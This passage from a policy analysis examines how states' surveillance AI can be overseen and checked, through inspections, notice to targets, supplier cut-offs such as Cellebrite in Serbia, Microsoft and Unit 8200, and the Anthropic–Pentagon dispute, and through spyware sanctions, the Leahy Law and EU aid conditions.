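| Unannounced visits | Inspectors log in without warning | The unit moves sensitive work to another system |

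Notice needs the most adaptation. A family helps a prisoner because it knows him and will protest. A lawyer with security clearance can protest for someone under surveillance, but cannot ask him why he called a foreign number four times in March. Britain has had this problem for years in closed court hearings, where special advocates see secret evidence and then may not discuss it with the person they represent. Later notice lets people explain themselves, but only after the surveillance has happened.

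Logged reasons are easier to require than recorded interrogations, but they are also easier to fake. A recording captures what the interrogator did, while a typed reason captures only what the officer chose to write. An automatic record of which files the officer opened, and for how long, is closer to a recording. It would also show when an officer had written careful reasons without opening any files.

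In the Georgian example, monitors made unannounced visits every week, and Petersen notes that visits normally have to be very frequent to deter anybody. An intelligence service inspected once a year would have about 50 weeks without a visit. Remote access makes weekly checks practical, so software may be easier to oversee than detention cells in this respect. Among the monitoring practices that Carver and Handley scored, the one most closely linked with less torture was that the authorities did not punish the monitors. Inspectors of AI systems would need the same protection.

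A visitor to a police station can talk to prisoners alone and look at their bruises, but an inspector at an intelligence service meets only the staff. The person who would know that a flag is wrong is at home, unaware of it. Independent counts such as Fatal Encounters are possible because a death leaves a body, a grieving family and usually a news report. The statistics and experiments in this section measure deaths, torture and use of force, so they would record no harm to a woman whom officers had watched for five years because of a faulty score, even if she had lost a visa or a job without learning why.

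Petersen's warning about torture without marks therefore applies more strongly to surveillance, which leaves no marks. If inspectors look only at flags from one system, an agency can move the same people onto a list that officers compile by hand. The number of flags would fall, and the agency would seem to have improved. To detect this, an overseer would have to count everyone the agency surveils, whatever method it uses.

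Officers who know that inspectors will read their decisions may also do less, as police seem to have done in Chicago and Rocinha. This is a gain if the service mostly watches the president's critics, but if it is looking for people who plant bombs, some of the harm falls on the victims of bombings. An inspector cannot tell which has happened from a fall in activity alone, and would need to know whom the officers had stopped watching.

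Outsiders can use hospital records, interviews and press reports to count deaths from strikes that rely on targeting AI. Custody safeguards don't carry over to these strikes, because they work in the hours after an arrest and an air strike has no such period. Protection has to come before the strike, or from comparisons afterwards that make commanders change the rules for the next one. If an army disclosed which strikes had relied on software, researchers could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without it, as Goh compared police departments, using a death count the army does not control.

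## Suppliers, export controls, sanctions and aid conditions

A security agency that turns away inspectors and ignores courts may still depend on a foreign company's software, a foreign data centre or a foreign government's money. The providers can withdraw these without the consent of anyone in the agency's country. Whether withdrawal achieves anything depends on what the agency loses, whether the abuse then stops, and how soon someone else supplies a substitute.

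Several of the best-documented cases concern tools for breaking into phones rather than AI. These tools collect the kind of data that surveillance AI analyzes, and their makers, like AI suppliers, must choose which customers to serve.

### Who sells surveillance AI to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, searched company announcements and news reports for international sales of face recognition technology. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from sellers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

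The table gives their averages for the 100 largest economies. They call a country a strong democracy if it scores at least 7 on Polity, a scale of political systems from −10 to 10. The last row is what remains after subtracting China and the United States.

| Average deals per importing country | 48 strong democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
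| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From everywhere else | 14.2 | 5.5 |

Strong democracies buy more of this technology than other countries do, partly because they are richer. The average weak democracy or autocracy made about a quarter of its deals with Chinese sellers and a tenth with American ones, so nearly two thirds involved sellers from other countries. German companies made 124 deals for "smart city" systems, second to Chinese companies with 158. Most of the other sellers are probably also based in democracies, which could therefore refuse more sales than the usual focus on China suggests.

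Beraja and colleagues estimate that, compared with its trade in other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy of similar size and distance. American sales showed no such difference. Weak democracies and autocracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year of unusually high unrest, but not in the years just before or after. The estimate for unrest is only just distinguishable from zero. If it is right, suppliers would have good reason to check orders from governments facing protests more closely.

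Among less democratic countries, five of the 23 that bought little Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became consolidated democracies, compared with one of the 21 that bought more. A difference of four countries is weak evidence, and the researchers suggest that a regime's decision to tighten control may cause both the purchases and the decline of elections.

The count relies on announced deals, so it misses secret sales to intelligence services. It also ends before language models came into wide use and cannot show whom buyers watched.

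### When a company cuts off a customer

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that unlocks phones and copies their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International accused the Serbian authorities of using this equipment on the phones of a journalist and an activist and then installing spyware called NoviSpy (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer*). The journalist had sent his phone to Amnesty for analysis after police returned it and he noticed that its settings had changed.

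About two months later, Cellebrite (2025) announced that it had investigated each claim and stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products. It did not name the agencies or say what they would have to do to get the products back. In *Serbia* (2025), Amnesty International asked for a halt to all such exports to Serbia until the country had effective, independent oversight of surveillance.

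Publicity alone had not stopped the practice. SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that Amnesty's laboratory found traces of Cellebrite's tool on the phone of a student activist. The authorities had held him on 25 December, days after Amnesty's report, when he tried to attend a ruling party rally. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia* quotes Amnesty's finding of at least two further cases and its view that the security services still expected impunity. The student's case predates the cut-off, so does not show whether the cut-off worked. The Serbian authorities probably had other tools, because Amnesty reported in March 2025 that two investigative journalists in Serbia had been sent links to Pegasus spyware that February.

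The forensic work had a wider effect than the suspension. The student's phone contained traces of an attack on flaws in Android, Google's phone software, and Google fixed them. The fixes affected every police force that relied on those flaws, including ones Cellebrite did not intend to cut off.

A police force can also keep using a device after the seller leaves. Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia and Belarus, and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported the following year that Russian investigators were still using its tools. Such a device probably becomes less useful only gradually, as new phone models come out.

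Microsoft could act faster against a customer because it owned the computers. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review and said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its vice-chair told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit in the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

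In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The later review succeeded because reporters told the company which unit to look at and where the data was. Microsoft said it checked its own business records without opening the customer's files. A cloud company can therefore investigate a complaint about a named unit much more easily than a general complaint about an army.

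Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off Unit 8200's access, and the unit appears to have needed only days to move its archive. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's account that the calls left the Dutch data centre soon after the first article, and that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other products. Unit 8200 lost some AI tools and the convenience of one very large supplier, but there is no evidence that it now intercepts fewer calls. A company that wants to deny a customer its archive would have to freeze the account before announcing a review.

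### When the customer punishes the supplier

The Pentagon reacted very differently from Unit 8200 when a supplier refused some uses of its product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, since 2024. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

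Anthropic's stated reasons were that Claude was too unreliable for lethal decisions without human control and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*: armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Many people would also prefer that elected officials, not a company's managers, decide how an army fights. That preference depends on the law actually limiting what officials can do, and in a low-accountability state "all lawful uses" means whatever the ruler allows.

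Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in March he formally named it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. His department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

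Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, though she noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose its suppliers. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

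On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still under way in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude.

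Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. Replacing a model on classified networks therefore took about seven months, during which the military could continue using the old one. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon ever wanted Claude for either of the two banned purposes, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal prevented anything.

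The court record also shows that Anthropic had little ability to enforce the ban. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The restrictions existed only in the contract. If a military unit had secretly broken them, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a leak, as Microsoft did. The same facts undermined the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage, and its lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models.

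The punishment can deter other suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A judge intervened, but a software company in a state without independent courts would have no one to appeal to if the state's security service demanded access, and its managers might fear prison more than lost revenue.

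### Blacklists, lawsuits and financial sanctions

Governments can act against a supplier that will not restrain itself. The best-known target is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus spyware. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to send American technology to a listed firm, and the department normally refuses to grant one.

The listing damaged NSO's business. A credit rating agency warned that the company might default on its debts, and the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its technology in 2022 after the White House objected. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. That decision may have protected more people than the listing, since it also applied to NSO's Israeli competitors. Pegasus nevertheless stayed in use, and the Serbian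 journalists received their links more than three years after the listing.

WhatsApp, which is owned by Meta, sued NSO in 2019, alleging that NSO had used its servers to send spyware to about 1,400 phones. Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

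The injunction probably matters more than the damages, since NSO had argued that it could put the company out of business. But it protects only WhatsApp and its users, not people whom NSO's customers target through another app or a text message. By the time NSO appealed, American investors had agreed to take control of the company, and it was lobbying to get off the blacklist, where it remained at the end of 2025.

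According to WhatsApp's lawyers, documents from the lawsuit also show that a government customer had little to do beyond entering a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse. A supplier in that position can cut off a single agency overnight without a foreign court, or choose not to. Because NSO kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not check whether it had disconnected the ten worst offenders or ten customers it could easily do without.

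The US Treasury imposed a harsher measure, financial sanctions, on Intellexa, a group of companies behind a rival spyware called Predator. These sanctions freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, and foreign banks tend to avoid them too. The Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, with one associate and five companies in March 2024, and added five people and another company that September. On 30 December 2025 it removed three of the seven people from the list because, an official said, they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Dilian and the companies remained on the list.

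If the official was right, three people leaving the business is a modest success for the sanctions, but the business continued without them. The security firm Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers fall after the first sanctions, then found new servers within months, and in 2025 identified what looked like a customer in Mozambique. In December 2025, Google's security researchers reported that Intellexa was still finding and selling new ways into phones. The same month, Amnesty and several news outlets published leaked training material which indicated that Intellexa's staff could log in to some customers' systems remotely. If so, the company could probably have seen whom its customers were targeting.

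The effects of sanctions on Chinese officials and companies are harder to assess. In October 2019 the United States blacklisted Xinjiang's police and several makers of surveillance equipment, including Hikvision and SenseTime. In July 2020 it sanctioned Zhu Hailun, who had been Xinjiang's top security official. The companies lost access to some American components but kept a large domestic market, and SenseTime sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange at the end of 2021. The leaked figures on how many people the Xinjiang platform flagged in a week date from 2017, and outsiders have no comparable figures from after the sanctions.

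### Conditions on aid

The Leahy Law applies to the security agencies themselves. It consists of two American statutes named after Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the first version in 1997. They prohibit the State and Defense Departments from giving training, equipment or other assistance to a foreign military or police unit when there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or extrajudicial killing. Assistance can resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

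The law has two unusual strengths. It requires credible information rather than a conviction, so it can work where the courts do not. It also applies to a unit instead of a whole country, which gives officials a smaller and less embarrassing sanction to impose. In January 2003, for example, Washington suspended help to a Colombian air force unit that had bombed the village of Santo Domingo just over four years earlier, killing 17 civilians.

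Research offers little evidence that the law makes armies behave better. In 2011 the State Department rejected 1,766 of the roughly 200,000 people and units it vetted, or about 0.9%. As with the Dutch approval committee, this low rate does not show how strict the vetting is. In 2014 the Fellowship of Reconciliation, an American peace group, and Colombian human rights researchers published a study of Colombian army brigades between 2000 and 2010, when soldiers killed thousands of civilians and many units presented the dead as guerrillas. They found that American assistance was associated with more reported killings. Washington may have helped the brigades that did the most fighting, so the study does not prove that aid caused killings, but it is strong evidence against the idea that vetting prevented them.

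Officials can also reorganize units so that they pass vetting. Around 2000, American officials could not support some Colombian brigades because of their records, so they trained new counter-narcotics battalions of soldiers they had vetted. The anthropologist Winifred Tate examined this way of applying the law in a 2011 study. The new battalions may have behaved better than the old brigades, but the old brigades kept fighting in the same war. Most other research, including a 2017 RAND Corporation study, covers how officials run the vetting, not how units behave afterwards.

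The main problem with applying the law to surveillance AI is its list of violations. A unit can lose its aid for torturing one prisoner, but usually not for wrongly watching 10,000 people because of a faulty score, unless the surveillance leads to a violation the law covers. The law also covers only assistance, so it doesn't apply when a government pays for its own software. Congress could add unlawful mass surveillance to the list, but embassies seldom have the evidence about secret flags that they would need to apply it.

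European governments have sometimes paid for the surveillance equipment themselves. The EU set up a trust fund for Africa in 2015, largely to reduce irregular migration. Privacy International and other groups complained that the fund had financed surveillance, including drones and phone-interception equipment for Niger, without checking the consequences. In November 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the European Commission had not done enough to assess the effect on human rights, and proposed that it do so before each such project.

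The Ombudsman's proposals are not binding, and this one came after the EU had approved most of the projects. In July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president. Donors can suspend payments after a coup, as the EU did, but they can't easily take back a phone-interception system that the new rulers already have. A prior assessment would therefore have to consider who might control the equipment in ten years as well as who has asked for it.

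### Substitutes, downloads and favourites

Critics of all these measures argue that buyers will turn to China, but the trade data only partly support this. Of the 23 American exporters that Beraja and colleagues studied, only three had published bans: IBM barred sales to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. The first ban dates from 2018, and China already sold disproportionately to less democratic countries before then, though to a lesser degree, so American restraint did not create China's market. There are no data on what would happen if most Western suppliers withdrew together, because that has never happened.

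The cases involving companies suggest that substitutes often come from competitors in the supplier's own country. Unit 8200 reportedly looked to Amazon, and the Pentagon to OpenAI, Google and xAI. A supplier's refusal would be much more effective if its direct competitors had the same rule. Agreements between competitors may raise antitrust problems, so a law that applies to all of them would be a sounder basis for such a rule.

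Losing an AI system even temporarily can protect people. If a system leads to 100 wrongful detentions a week, six months without it would prevent about 2,600, unless officers wrongly detained as many people by other means, as officials with arrest quotas, like those in Xinjiang, probably would.

Downloadable models are a harder objection to answer. Several developers publish the complete files of their language models, and anybody can run a copy on their own computers. Neither a court nor the developer can take the copies back. Spyware loses its value quickly because phone makers keep repairing the flaws it uses, but languages change slowly, so a model that can summarise intercepted calls this year will do it about as well next year without help from anyone. Unit 8200 was already building its own model in early 2025.

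An agency still needs chips, engineers and a lot of data to turn such a model into a working surveillance system, and suppliers can refuse to provide these. Chips are probably the easiest to control because few companies make the best ones, but an agency that only wants to read text does not need the best ones. Export controls are therefore likely to slow a large programme more than a small, targeted one.

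The third objection, that supplier governments apply their rules selectively, is largely correct. While the United States was blacklisting foreign spyware firms, its immigration agency had a $2 million contract with another spyware maker, Paragon, which it paused in 2024 and revived in August 2025. American officials concluded in 2024 that five Israeli units had committed gross violations, but they accepted that Israel had dealt with all five cases, so none of the units lost aid. Companies are selective as well. In early 2026 Citizen Lab published evidence that authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones in Jordan and Kenya, and Cellebrite did not respond at the time as it had in Serbia.

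Unequal enforcement still helps the people it reaches. A Serbian activist would be no better off if Cellebrite were equally lenient everywhere. But unequal enforcement weakens deterrence, because a security service can reasonably expect to avoid enforcement if its government has a powerful ally or buys enough from the supplier.

### What the more successful withdrawals had in common

No supplier action, sanction or aid condition described here is known to have ended an agency's abuses. Some took something away from an agency or its supplier, and these had three features that the weaker measures mostly lacked.

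| Measure | Named user | Proof | Could the supplier cut the user off? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite in Serbia | Yes | Traces on victims' phones | Partly, through licences and updates | Use suspended, later conduct unknown |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Yes | Press investigation and the company's records | Yes, it hosted the service | Some services ended, data moved |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Yes | No breach alleged | No | Supplier replaced in about seven months |
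| WhatsApp against NSO | No, only the seller | Traces on WhatsApp's servers | Yes, NSO ran the system | Seller barred from one route |
| Sanctions on Intellexa | No, only the seller | Traces on phones and servers | Probably | Three people left, sales continued |
| Leahy Law | Yes, by unit | Credible reports | Yes, for aid only | Few refusals |

Naming the user matters because a company loses little by suspending one customer, but loses all its sales in a country by leaving it. Technical proof matters because it is hard to deny. Serbia's police could dispute a journalist's memory of a traffic stop, but they could not easily explain the spyware on his phone. Surveillance AI rarely leaves such traces, so the proof has to come from inside the agency or from the supplier's records.

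A supplier can partly design the third feature, continuing dependence. It could run the software on its own servers, or sell a licence that expires every few months unless the supplier renews it. It could also keep a usage log that the agency can't edit. Each of these gives the supplier power over an agency that may be doing lawful and urgent work. The Pentagon objects to this, and many governments will refuse to buy on such terms, though smaller and poorer ones have less choice.

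A renewable licence would also let a supplier act on Amnesty's demand about Serbia. The supplier could renew only if an inspector confirmed seeing the files, and would first have to check that the inspector was independent of the agency.
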